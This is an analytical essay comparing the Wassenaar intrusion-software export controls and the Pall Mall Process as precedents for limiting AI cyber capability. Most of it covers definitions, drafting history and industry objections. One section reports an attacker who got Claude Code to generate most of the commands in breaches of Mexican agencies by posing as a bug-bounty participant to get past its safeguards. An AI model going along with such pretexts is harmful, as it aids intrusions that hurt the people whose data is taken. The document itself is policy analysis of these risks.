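# The Wassenaar intrusion-software controls and the Pall Mall Process as precedents for limiting AI cyber capability

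## What the two agreements are and why they are compared with limits on AI

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and on "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. In 2013 its members extended those controls to tools for making and running "intrusion software", roughly the programs that slip past a device's defences and then take its data or take control of it. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, describes this as the first international effort to regulate commercial spyware directly. The Pall Mall Process followed in 2024 as a voluntary initiative of Britain and France. Both agreements concern hacking tools that people write and sell, but they are now also relevant to whether states could agree to limit AI models that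 can break into computers.

### Flaws, exploits and spyware

Suppose a phone has a messaging app that shows a small preview of every picture it receives. The programmers forgot to make the app check each picture file's actual size. That mistake is a flaw, or vulnerability, and it usually does no harm. Then somebody discovers that a picture file malformed in a particular way makes the app run instructions hidden inside the file. The malformed file is an exploit, meaning code or a technique that uses a flaw to make software do what its owner did not allow. The hidden instructions download spyware, a program that copies the phone owner's messages, switches on the microphone and sends the results to a stranger. A company that sells such tools to governments is a spyware vendor.

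The flaw is a zero-day while the app's maker does not know of it and has no fix for it. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes what the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), the initiative's founding declaration, calls an "n-day". An attacker must then look for phones whose owners have not installed the update.

Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that many countries already make it a crime to write and spread malware, the general name for malicious programs, while few have rules about flaws and exploits. This is because a flaw is only a particularly important kind of programming mistake, and the best way to prove that it exists is to write a working exploit for it. A researcher who wants the app's maker to repair the picture preview therefore does much the same work as an attacker, until the researcher reports the result and the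 attacker uses or sells it.

Companies also hire penetration testers, specialists who break into a client's network to show where its defences fail. Their software overlaps so closely with attack tools that *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a British official's slides for the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives both penetration-testing software and a commercial malware toolkit for police forces as examples of controlled items.

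### How an export control works

An export control starts from a list of numbered entries, each describing an item, often with technical thresholds. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives the example of entry 6A001 in the EU's list, which covers certain acoustic systems. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its national authority for a licence, and the authority considers the item, the buyer and the likely use before granting or refusing it.

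The lists cover software and "technology" as well as goods. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so emailing a design can require a licence just as shipping a machine can. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that this definition could conceivably include a trained AI model. Two conditions narrow the controls considerably. The information must be "required" for the controlled performance of a listed item, and rules generally exempt anything in the public domain, which in Wassenaar usage means available without restrictions on further dissemination. The second condition exempts open-source hacking tools. On its face, it would also exempt an open-weight AI model, one whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download.

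Licensing every shipment of every listed item would overwhelm exporters and officials, so governments write licence exceptions. These let exporters ship a listed item without an individual licence if they meet stated conditions, such as selling to a buyer in an allied country. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived American guidance page, allowed exceptions even for certain items that Wassenaar members class as sensitive, and the US government promised to share as much information as possible about what its exporters sent to non-members.

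A catch-all control requires a licence for an item that is not on a control list, because of its probable user or use. The usual triggers, according to SIPRI, are use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Neither trigger covers a police force's use of intrusion software to read a journalist's messages.

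American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. A firm may therefore need a licence before it shows a controlled design to one of its own engineers who is on a work visa. This can burden software companies more than the control on foreign sales does, because their research teams are often international.

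National laws set the penalties, which commonly range from fines and loss of export rights to imprisonment for deliberate violations. Authorities can impose them only if someone notices the violation. Customs officers can inspect physical goods, but software and know-how mostly travel over networks, where authorities see far less. Brockmann writes that enforcement then has to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics, and that some companies and researchers do not realise they are exporters.

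### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM, a Cold War committee through which 17 Western and allied states kept sensitive goods from communist countries. COCOM closed in March 1994. In December 1995, its members and several other states, including Russia, agreed on a replacement at Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. The 33 founding states put it into operation in 1996. India became the 42nd participant after a decision in December 2017.

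Wassenaar was looser than COCOM, the body before it. COCOM members could review and veto one another's sales in advance. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that Wassenaar has no such step. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, a member also has no duty to refuse a sale that another member has already refused. The WTO describes Wassenaar's decisions as politically binding. They become law in a member state only when that state writes them into its own rules.

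The participating states meet in plenary, normally once a year in Vienna, and adopt every change to the lists by consensus. Each state then decides for itself whether to allow or deny a transfer, a decision that the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page calls the "sole responsibility" of each participating state. Every six months, members report to each other on their arms transfers to countries outside the group and on their transfers and refusals of certain dual-use items. They keep their deliberations confidential.

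Nobody inspects whether members of the Wassenaar Arrangement comply with it. NTI, a Washington non-proliferation organisation, describes the regime in its profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Members' self-reporting has also been incomplete. The Arms Control Association records that in earlier years a few members consistently refused to take full part in the voluntary exchanges on dual-use goods, though participation has reportedly improved. Outsiders also struggle to assess whether the controls work because, Korzak finds, nobody systematically collects and publishes the necessary data on licence applications, approvals and refusals.

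She also stresses that Wassenaar controls cover only the transfer of an item, not its development, production, possession or use, which matters for any comparison with AI. A member state can build any intrusion tools and use them at home without breaking a commitment under the arrangement.

Two of the most important absentees are China and Israel. Chinese officials have historically been wary of what they saw as a Western suppliers' cartel. Israel, which has a large technology industry and some of the best-known spyware vendors, voluntarily aligns itself with the lists. *Israel Export Control Information*, published by the American export-control agency BIS, states that Israel requires authorisation for exports of all items on the Wassenaar lists. Israel still seems to follow them. When it abolished its old encryption order in November 2024, it kept controls only on exports of Wassenaar-listed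 items, according to the law firm Goldfarb. Korzak, however, finds Israel's controls on intrusion software less stringent than what Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. Her finding is the better guide to that category because she addresses it specifically.

Russia, by contrast, is a founding member, and any member can block a decision because decisions require consensus. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the summary of a chapter in its 2026 yearbook, attributes the failure of several proposed list additions to a Russian veto. A growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. For example, the EU's 2025 update added EU-only entries on quantum computers and very powerful chips, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

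The arrangement still functions, though on a smaller scale. At the December 2025 plenary, members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). SIPRI saw no significant effort to dismantle it or related regimes, which suggests that many states still value a common list even when they can't agree on the newest items.

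### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process on 6 February 2024 at Lancaster House in London, at a conference of states, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society groups. The process addresses the market in commercial cyber intrusion capabilities (CCICs), which are hacking tools and services for sale, including spyware, vulnerabilities and hacking for hire. It works through soft law, meaning public commitments that are not legally binding. These so far include the founding declaration and a code of practice for states.

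### Why AI enters the comparison

Frontier AI models, the most capable ones at a given time, can now do parts of this work themselves. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single hacker used commercial AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of citizens' records. The figures come from the firm Gambit Security, as reported in a bulletin by the consultancy Ankura (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generated about 75% of the commands that the attacker ran remotely. Over 34 sessions, 1,088 written requests led to 5,317 executed commands. The attacker got past the tool's safeguards partly by exploiting the overlap between attack and defence, pretending to take part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies reward people who report flaws.

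The case is good evidence that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks, but weaker evidence that it gives attackers new skills. The hacker got in through unpatched systems and weak passwords, and used AI tools to refine exploits for 20 flaws that were already public. In July 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further, predicting that attackers will soon be able to launch "fully autonomous attacks" covering a whole intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. The agency made this prediction while announcing plans for its own AI-powered defence.

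A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, disputes that the danger justifies controls. It argues that missiles and chemical weapons have done visible harm, while the threat from AI remains imaginary. The Mexican breaches are evidence against that claim. The commentary's other objection is harder to answer. It reports a Chinese announcement of two or three programs that match Mythos, an Anthropic model, in finding vulnerabilities, and questions what controls would deny a country that already has the capability.

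Some people propose that states go further and agree to limit or halt the training of more capable models once models reach a dangerous level of cyber capability. This would restrict the development of AI models, whereas Wassenaar restricts only the transfer of the items it covers. The export controls on AI models that the United States and China began to apply or draft in 2026 are closer to Wassenaar. The older agreements are still relevant to the proposal because their negotiators also had to deal with software that anyone can copy, that defenders need as much as attackers do, and that rival governments want for themselves.

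Any international limit on AI cyber capability would have to pass three tests, and the history of the two agreements offers evidence on each.

The first is definition. The parties need wording that separates what they limit from what they leave alone, and that an engineer and a licensing officer would apply the same way. For some goods, a numerical threshold is enough. Wassenaar members once agreed to control machine tools that cut metal along five axes if they could position a short axis to within 3 micrometres. Nobody has a comparable threshold for an exploit. General-purpose AI models pose another difficulty, because the same model that finds flaws also writes ordinary software. Brockmann warns that controlling all transfers of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

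The second test is verification, the means by which parties check whether the others comply. Wassenaar members largely rely on one another's assurances. That may be tolerable when a violation means one more sale of spyware. A state that stopped training its best models would risk more, and would presumably want better proof that its rivals had stopped too.

Finally, an agreement needs state buy-in, which means that the states that matter have to join, apply the rules at home and stay. China is not a member of Wassenaar and has no commitments under it. Russia is a member and can block additions to the control lists, because they require consensus. An AI agreement that included every important developer and kept the consensus rule would let each of them block additions too.

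## 2011 to 2013: how intrusion software was defined and listed

According to the trade newsletter WTTL (2013), European members of the Wassenaar Arrangement first proposed the controls on intrusion software after finding that European firms had supplied Muammar Gaddafi with covert internet-monitoring systems before Libyans overthrew him. Guest, reporting for the science news site SciDev.Net, wrote that the press had also found governments using sophisticated technology against dissent in Bahrain, Syria and Vietnam.

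Brochures, manuals and contracts that activists published are the best evidence of what the vendors sold. Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a study published by the digital-rights group Access Now, uses them to describe two product lines: FinFisher, then sold by Gamma Group, and Remote Control System, sold by the Italian company Hacking Team. Both vendors said they sold only to government agencies. In June 2010, Gamma and a partner firm, Dreamlab, negotiated a contract to install a system in Oman that infects computers through the internet provider. The deal included 45 paid days of network analysis, installation, training and related work. In Turkmenistan, the same product gave the authorities access to all of the country's international internet traffic.

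The campaign for controls took about two years. In *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, published a week after the decision, the London campaign group Privacy International credited leaked sales documents, newspaper investigations, lawsuits, technical research by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament.

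### Two proposals with mixed purposes

Britain proposed a control on "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", and France proposed one on systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network. The members adopted both at their plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2013.

Supporters of the controls had different aims. Many campaigners wanted to protect dissidents. The British official whose slides explained the new entry to other governments for the Wassenaar Arrangement described the concern as companies that build hacking toolkits and attacks by criminals and states. Schaake gave both reasons, warning that exported systems could be used against Europe in a cyber attack or in corporate espionage. The plenary's public statement referred to harm to "international and regional security and stability", and neither new entry mentions human rights.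 These aims call for different wording, because a control meant to protect dissidents could concentrate on secret monitoring, while a control on offensive cyber tools also has to cover software that alters or sabotages a system.

Governments could already control some surveillance exports before 2013. Wassenaar members listed equipment for intercepting mobile phone traffic in 2012, and Anderson notes that Britain reportedly controlled FinFisher that year because it used encryption. But encryption was incidental to what made FinFisher dangerous, and a vendor could in principle have removed or changed it. The British proposal was an attempt to control spyware based on what it does to its target instead.

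### The definition, clause by clause

Entries in the computer category usually set a numerical threshold. At the same plenary, members raised the threshold for controlled computers from 3.0 to 8.0 Weighted TeraFLOPS, a measure of processing speed, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013). They had no comparable unit for intrusion software, so they defined it by its behaviour.

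The definition has two halves, and a program has to satisfy both. The first half concerns design. The software must be "specially designed or modified" either to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. The second half concerns what the software does. It must either extract or change data, or modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. In logical form, the test is:

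(avoids detection OR defeats protections) AND (takes or changes data OR redirects a program)

"Monitoring tools" are products, such as antivirus software and firewalls, that watch what happens on a device. Devices here include phones and smart meters. "Protective countermeasures" are techniques that keep code running safely, and the definition gives three examples. Data Execution Prevention stops a computer from running anything stored in memory reserved for data. Address Space Layout Randomisation (ASLR) loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Sandboxing confines a program to a small part of the system.

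In the earlier picture-preview example, the standard execution path is the app's normal routine of reading a file and drawing a small image, and the malformed file diverts the app from that routine. But modern programs often let outsiders change what they do, which makes the standard path less clear. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues give the example of the Firefox browser, which had more than ten thousand add-ons that mix outside instructions into its own code, in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research ... At Risk* (2014). They suggest reading "standard" as "expected by developers", which would remove this problem, although the definition does not say so.

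The controls exclude ordinary software mainly through the phrase "specially designed." Anderson treats it as a defined term that covers only items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function. On that reading, software with an incidental use in hacking would fall outside the controls. But Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, which draws on conversations with people who drafted the controls, reports that the phrase had no definition in most countries and circumstances and had confused both exporters and governments. If that is right, two licensing officers could apply the same words to the same program and reach different conclusions.

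A note to the definition also excludes several kinds of software:

- hypervisors, which let one computer run several simulated ones;
- debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and inspect it;
- reverse-engineering tools, which help an analyst work out how a finished program operates;
- digital rights management software, which restricts the copying of music, films and other works;
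- asset-tracking and recovery software that a manufacturer, administrator or user installs, for example to find a stolen laptop.

Of the excluded products, asset-tracking software is the most like spyware, because both report on a device to someone elsewhere. Anderson doubted that spyware vendors could avoid the controls by relabelling their products as asset trackers, since a company that tracks its own laptops has no need to hide from antivirus software. The omissions from the exclusions are more troublesome. Privacy International could not establish why the experts excluded debuggers but not security research products in general. Bratus and colleagues add that the exclusions name whole products, while the definition describes basic operations inside them. For example, a debugger contains a component that interrupts another program and diverts it. If a developer distributes that component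 alone, it may not count as a "debugger" and so may not be excluded.

### Why the list leaves out intrusion software itself

After defining intrusion software, the members added to the control list the things people use to make and run it, but not the software itself. The following table shows the three main entries, with examples from Anderson's review of vendors' products and services.

| Entry | What it covers | Examples |
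|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | FinFly ISP, which inserts spyware into files while an internet provider's customers download them; FinUSB, which infects a computer through its USB port |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes | FinSpy Agent, the operator's control screen; FinFly Web, which creates fake websites that offer infected updates |
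| 4.E.1.c | Technology for the development of intrusion software | Design advice before an installation, including a survey of the customer's network |

The British official gave two reasons for this two-step design. First, every copy of intrusion software is different, which makes it hard to describe as an item. Second, if the list named intrusion software itself, a traveller who flew from London to Cairo with spyware on her laptop could violate export controls without knowing it. The drafters also told Privacy International that a direct control would have hindered researchers and antivirus companies, who send one another malware samples.

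The design therefore leaves out FinSpy, the program that runs on the victim's phone, although FinFisher charged customers at least €1,170 for each device they targeted. The members could still restrict the trade by controlling the surrounding system, because a police force that had only the spyware could do little without a means of delivering it and a server to receive the stolen data.

The entry on technology, however, breaks the two-step pattern by controlling the know-how for developing intrusion software itself. An exporter could therefore send spyware abroad without a licence but would need one to send the private instructions for building it. Wassenaar's general definition of "development" is also broad, covering every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. Technology in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt, but much security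 research is practical and stays private until the maker of the flawed product issues a fix.

Anderson considers the technology entry comparatively restrained because it covers only development, whereas most such entries also cover production and use. He concludes that it would not apply to user training or after-sales support, for which FinFisher's customers paid up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The controls may reach further than he suggests, because another entry covers technology for using any software listed in the computer category, which could include some training on a spyware control screen.

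### The narrower entry on network surveillance

The French proposal became entry 5.A.1.j, which covers equipment for watching the traffic of a whole network. Its text in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (14) 2* (2015) sets five requirements. On a large network, such as a national internet backbone, the system must:

1. analyse traffic at the level of applications such as email and chat;
2. extract selected content, along with data about who communicated and when;
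3. index what it extracts;
4. be specially designed to search the results by personal details, such as a name, phone number or group membership;
5. be specially designed to map a person's or group's relationships.

A system with only four of these features falls outside the entry, as does one specially designed for marketing or for managing a network's quality of service. Anderson found that EAGLE, a product of the French company Amesys, would need a licence, while filtering and inspection equipment from Blue Coat and Sandvine would not, because that equipment did not map relationships.

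The entry might cover only a small part of a surveillance system. The Italian company Area, for example, planned to supply the Syrian authorities with a monitoring centre built from several firms' products. Devices from Qosmos would inspect the traffic, and software from Utimaco would store the results. Area's own program, MCR Studio, would work out who was connected to whom. Anderson judges that only MCR Studio would probably meet all the entry's requirements. American rules partly address this by forbidding an exporter to sell parts separately when the exporter knows the buyer will combine them into a listed system.

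Privacy International thought the entry on intrusion software too broad and the one on network surveillance too narrow. The difference comes largely from how each combines its conditions. A product must meet every condition in 5.A.1.j, the network surveillance entry, so a vendor can escape the control by leaving out a feature. The definition of intrusion software requires only one condition from each of two pairs, and entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 then cover products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with such software. A narrow entry gives ordinary businesses more certainty but misses equipment that governments use against their critics. The French official who presented 5.A.1.j said that it controls only unlawful interception, but its wording contains no test of lawfulness. Like the British entry on intrusion software, it defines products by their technical features.

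### Five programs under the 2013 text

Spyware control servers such as FinSpy Master and Hacking Team's RCS Server collect data from infected devices and let the customer manage the operation. To classify such a server, an official first has to examine the program on the victim's phone. FinFisher advertised that its product could bypass 40 antivirus systems, and the program is built to copy data, so it meets both parts of the definition of intrusion software. Because the vendor designed the server to communicate with that program, the server falls under 4.D.4, or under 4.A.5 if the vendor supplies it as hardware. The drafters had this kind of server in mind, and their wording fits it well.

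Metasploit is an open-source penetration-testing framework that lets a tester use exploits to gain remote access to a computer. Its function would place it under 4.D.4, because testers use it to deliver code that defeats a device's protections and runs outside instructions, but it is exempt because anyone can obtain it. A similar product loses that exemption if the company sells it only to vetted professionals or has to give each buyer substantial support. The American draft rule of 2015, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, accordingly included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software. Treating the two products differently because of how they are distributed is awkward, since a responsible seller of such tools ought to check who its customers are.

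An automatic updater fetches new code from a software company and replaces part of a program on the user's machine. This changes system data, which meets the second half of the definition. An ordinary updater does not meet the first half, because it works with the operating system's permission and does not try to avoid detection. Hospital servers and industrial machines that have to run around the clock are a harder case. Engineers repair their software while it is running, which is called hot-patching, and the patching program must first search memory for the parts that ASLR has scattered. Bratus and colleagues argue that this search defeats ASLR on any natural reading. If they are right, the patch is intrusion software and the system that delivers it needs an export licence. The drafters could reply that the engineers designed the program to make repairs, but the engineers also wrote its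 search routine specifically to get around ASLR, so the phrase "specially designed" does not settle the matter.

Antivirus software can hook into other programs, which means diverting a program at a chosen point to run outside code before it continues. This lets the antivirus software inspect what the program is about to do. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path in this way. Developers use Microsoft's Detours library to hook into programs so they can monitor and repair them, while malware authors use it to attach malicious code. Bratus and colleagues say that Detours squarely fits the definition. Their argument is convincing on the second half of the definition, because Detours does change a program's execution path. It is less convincing on the first half, because this alone does not show that Microsoft designed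 Detours to avoid detection or defeat protections. Anderson classes BlackICE and antivirus products as outside the definition, which seems the better reading for most of them. It remains unclear whether the definition covers a security product that has to get past an operating system's restrictions to install itself.

To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher writes a proof-of-concept exploit that breaks out of an app's sandbox and runs a harmless instruction. The exploit meets both parts of the definition of intrusion software. On the two-step reading, the researcher can still send it to the app's maker abroad without a licence, because intrusion software itself is not on the control list. But the researcher might need a licence to share a private explanation of how to build the exploit, which could count as technology for developing intrusion software, or the tool that generated it,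 which could fall under 4.D.4.

The drafters told Privacy International that they did not mean to control zero-day exploits or the reporting of flaws. The British official's slides likewise listed malware samples and bug bounty reports as needing no licence. The 2015 American draft, however, counted "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and exploitation as controlled technology. Governments thus drew opposite conclusions about ordinary security research from nearly the same text, and researchers strongly opposed the American reading.

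### Strengths and weaknesses of defining by function

The 2013 text defined intrusion software by what it does, so the definition still applied if a vendor renamed its spyware or rewrote the code. A list of product names or a description of particular code would have gone out of date. The 2013 definition also covered companies the drafters had never heard of, and infection through a website, a USB port or an internet provider. Anderson identified ten companies whose products matched the definition, although the campaign had concentrated on a few notorious ones.

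The 2013 definition is weak because it covers techniques that attackers and defenders both use. Bratus and colleagues compare modifying an execution path to the saws and hammers of carpentry. It is hard to tell from a saw's design whether its owner will build a house or break into one, and the same is true of code that searches memory or diverts a program. A penetration tester differs from an intruder in having the computer owner's permission, but permission is not part of the definition.

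The two-step design assumes that people can tell intrusion software from the tools that produce and run it, and automation makes that harder. Programmers routinely move functions out of individual programs and into shared libraries and generators to save work and reduce errors. By 2014, security researchers were doing the same with systems that automatically search a program for flaws and write exploits for them. Such a system helps defenders decide which flaws to repair first, but it also generates intrusion software, so it matches 4.D.4 more closely than a hand-written exploit does. The same difficulty returned in 2026, when governments began to apply export controls to AI models that can find and exploit flaws. The legal site Just Security raised a related difficulty, questioning whether a line of code that installs a security auditor's tool differs technically from one that installs FinFisher.

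The drafters told Privacy International that the controls would cover a product only if its maker had designed it for intrusion, not merely because it was useful for that purpose. In Britain, an exporter unsure about a product could ask officials to classify it, and they would consider what it was originally designed to do. Britain also had a strong reason to protect legitimate firms, since it was spending £860 million over five years to promote its own cyber-security industry. The spyware systems of the time were not hard to recognise. Anderson notes that vendors sold them only to governments, built their parts to work together and supported customers for years. He recommends that officials look at the marketing, the customers and any connection to known spyware as well as the technical specification.

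These answers would probably satisfy an exporter who trusted the officials, but they offer less to a researcher without a lawyer who has to decide whether emailing a colleague abroad is a crime. The answers also shift the decision away from what the software does. Officials who consult brochures and customer lists are judging its purpose and use, which the definition covers only through the words "specially designed". Just Security accepted that the drafters had meant to target systems like FinFisher, but objected that the wording did not clearly distinguish such systems from other software.

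Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing intrusion with "exfiltration", meaning roughly the transmission of other people's data without the informed permission of the data's creator or of the computer's user or administrator. Because this definition depends on permission, it would release most of the defensive tools in the five examples. But software that only sabotages a computer sends no data out, so much of what Britain had called offensive cyber tools would also escape control. The proposal also seems to control the surveillance software directly, in place of the two-step design, which would again cover a traveller who carries an infected laptop through an airport. Wassenaar members kept intrusion as the basis of the control. When they revised the text in 2017, they narrowed the hardware and software entries to tools for "command and control", according to an American rule notice on govinfo.

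## 2014 to 2015: the American draft rule and the security researchers' revolt

Wassenaar members agreed on a single text in December 2013, but they turned it into law in different ways. In some countries, changes to the list take effect automatically. The European Union copied the new entries almost word for word in October 2014, and they came into force on 31 December. *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States*, by Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, describes how several US departments review each change and frequently reword it to suit American interests and regulations. Wassenaar permits both approaches. Ruohonen and Kimppa call this freedom "discretion" and point out that it exposes enforcement to national politics, including economic policy.

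BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, usually publishes agreed changes as a final rule. While drafting this one, its officials grew worried that the entry on technology for developing intrusion software reached much further than they had understood in 2013. They therefore published a proposal and asked for comments. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary in charge, gave this account at a congressional hearing in January 2016 and called the step unprecedented (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017). In the proposal, published on 20 May 2015, BIS admitted that it did not know what the rule's impact would be.

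### What the draft required

Under the draft in the Federal Register, exporters would have needed a licence to send any of the newly listed tools or technology to any country except Canada. BIS also removed almost every licence exception, leaving mainly the one for exports to the US government or on its behalf. Many penetration-testing products use encryption, and their makers would have lost the exception that lets companies ship most encryption products without individual licences. The draft had no exception for security research, for reporting a flaw to the product's maker or for sharing information within a company. BIS expected to compensate by issuing broad licences for certain users and destinations.

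Officials would have treated applications in three ways:

- They would have looked favourably on exports to American companies and their subsidiaries outside certain restricted countries, to some commercial partners in listed countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.
- They would have judged most other exports case by case, considering national security and foreign policy, including the promotion of human rights.
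- They would have presumed against any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence deep inside a system.

The presumption of denial was a serious problem for penetration testers. A testing framework that lets its user load new exploits can load a zero-day as easily as a known exploit, so on a literal reading it "supports" zero-days even if the vendor supplies none. Each applicant would have had to explain how its product ruled out zero-day support, or state that the product had it, and give BIS the relevant source code on request.

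BIS estimated that the application form took 58 minutes to complete. Symantec, an American antivirus company, told the U.S. House hearing that it needed six months on average to develop an application. The figures presumably measure different things, since a company has to classify its product before filling in the form, but the gap suggests that BIS had little idea of the work involved.

The American text also went further than the agreement required. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued that a plain reading of the draft seemed to control exploits themselves, which Wassenaar's drafters had deliberately left off the list. It added that Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program many malformed inputs. BIS published 32 answers to try to settle such questions, but these prompted further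 complaints. Bratus (2015), a comment by the Dartmouth computer scientist who had criticised the Wassenaar definition the year before, found that the answers left the language broad and ambiguous.

### What the critics argued

BIS received 264 comments, nearly all negative, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Cisco, as well as academics, civil-liberties groups and members of Congress. Cisco, like many other critics, called the aim of limiting trade in weaponised software well-intentioned but asked for a revised text.

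Bratus and colleagues had already made much of the technical case in their October 2014 paper. They used automatic exploit generation to show how a tool that matches entry 4.D.4 can have a purely defensive aim. Engineers who verify software ordinarily try to prove that a program always stays within a description of safe behaviour. An automatic exploit generator instead searches for a path through the program on which an attacker could take control, and if it finds one, it produces the input that leads there. That input is a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is dangerous.

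Bratus and colleagues add that protections such as ASLR, which places a program's parts at random locations in memory, emerged from a long exchange between attackers and defenders. They fear a repeat of the 1990s, when American export controls on strong encryption discouraged its use while engineers were designing the internet's main protocols. The comparison is plausible, though export law was only one influence on those protocols.

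According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Symantec, FireEye and other security vendors objected that the definition covered their programs that protect individual computers by "hooking" into the system and changing its code. But as with Microsoft's Detours library, hooking alone meets only half of the definition.

*Rethinking Intrusion Software*, a Microsoft paper by Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues (2016), gives a harder example. Analysts often run a suspicious file in an isolated test environment to see what it does. Malware authors know this, so their programs check for signs of a test environment and do nothing harmful if they find any. Analysts therefore hide their monitoring software from the malware, using methods that the paper compares to a rootkit's. Microsoft's tool hides from malware, not from a victim's antivirus software, so a licensing officer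 could reasonably exclude it, but the definition describes monitoring tools broadly enough that the officer might not. If the officer also accepted the comparison with a rootkit, the draft rule would have presumed denial.

The most widely shared objection concerned the sharing of information. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Its engineers discuss flaws in emails, bug-tracking systems and code reviews, and sometimes in person, and any of these exchanges could involve a colleague abroad or a foreign national in the same office. BIS had said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not be controlled, but Google thought some of it still would be. Martin and Willis asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer, and for the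 freedom to share information about intrusion software with Google's engineers wherever they work.

Symantec made a similar estimate. It held fewer than a dozen licences and expected to need at least 1,000. It would have had to wait for a licence before discussing much of its research with an American citizen at one of its own overseas centres. Security companies also run systems that automatically pass data about attacks between countries, and nobody can apply for a licence mid-exchange.

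These figures came from companies with a commercial interest in defeating the rule, and nobody tested them. But the complaint doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because the draft had no exception for sharing within a company. Officials also conceded much of the complaint. Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation to Wassenaar, told the hearing that many of the comments were "right on the mark".

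### The licences for one flaw

VMware, an American software company, described how it had recently repaired critical flaws that small European research firms had found in its products. In one case, the researcher was in Poland and his parent company was in the Netherlands. VMware's response team was split between the United States and Canada, the engineers who wrote the fix were in India, and several employees in the American offices were foreign nationals. Researchers in such cases often send sample exploit code because engineers can understand a flaw faster from code than from a written description.

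The table lists the transfers that Iain Mulholland, VMware's senior security engineer, described to Congress and compares his count of licences with the draft rule's text.

| Transfer | Whose rules | VMware's count | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland to the Netherlands | Polish | One licence | The American draft would not have changed this |
| Poland to the United States | Polish | One licence | Same |
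| Netherlands to the United States | Dutch | One licence | Same |
| United States to Canada | American | One licence | The draft exempted Canada |
| Inside the United States, to foreign staff | American | Several licences | Deemed exports |
| United States to India | American | Not counted | The draft required a licence |

VMware's count was therefore wrong in both directions. VMware also treated the exploit itself as controlled. If the exploit was unlisted, the European licences would have been needed only for any accompanying tools or private know-how. The same question applied to the American licences, and it was also unclear whether the American draft covered exploits at all.

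BIS might have looked favourably on an export to VMware's engineers in India. But a newly reported flaw has no fix, so an exploit for it is a zero-day exploit, and the presumption of denial could have applied to the material the engineers needed to write the fix. The researcher also might not have known which country he was exporting to, because he would have sent his report to a general security address whose staff worked in rotation around the world.

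### Predicted harm and documented harm

The American draft never took effect, so claims about the harm it would have done are predictions. The evidence of actual harm consists of a few cases from countries that had already adopted the 2013 text.

The best-documented case is HP's withdrawal from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into popular phones. Threatpost, a security news site, reported that HP and its Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws, had declined to take part in the November 2015 contest in Japan because of that country's version of the controls. HP blamed the difficulty of obtaining "real-time import/export licenses", according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, and had reportedly spent more than $1 million researching the rules. *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, a message from the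 organiser (Ruiu, 2015), called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

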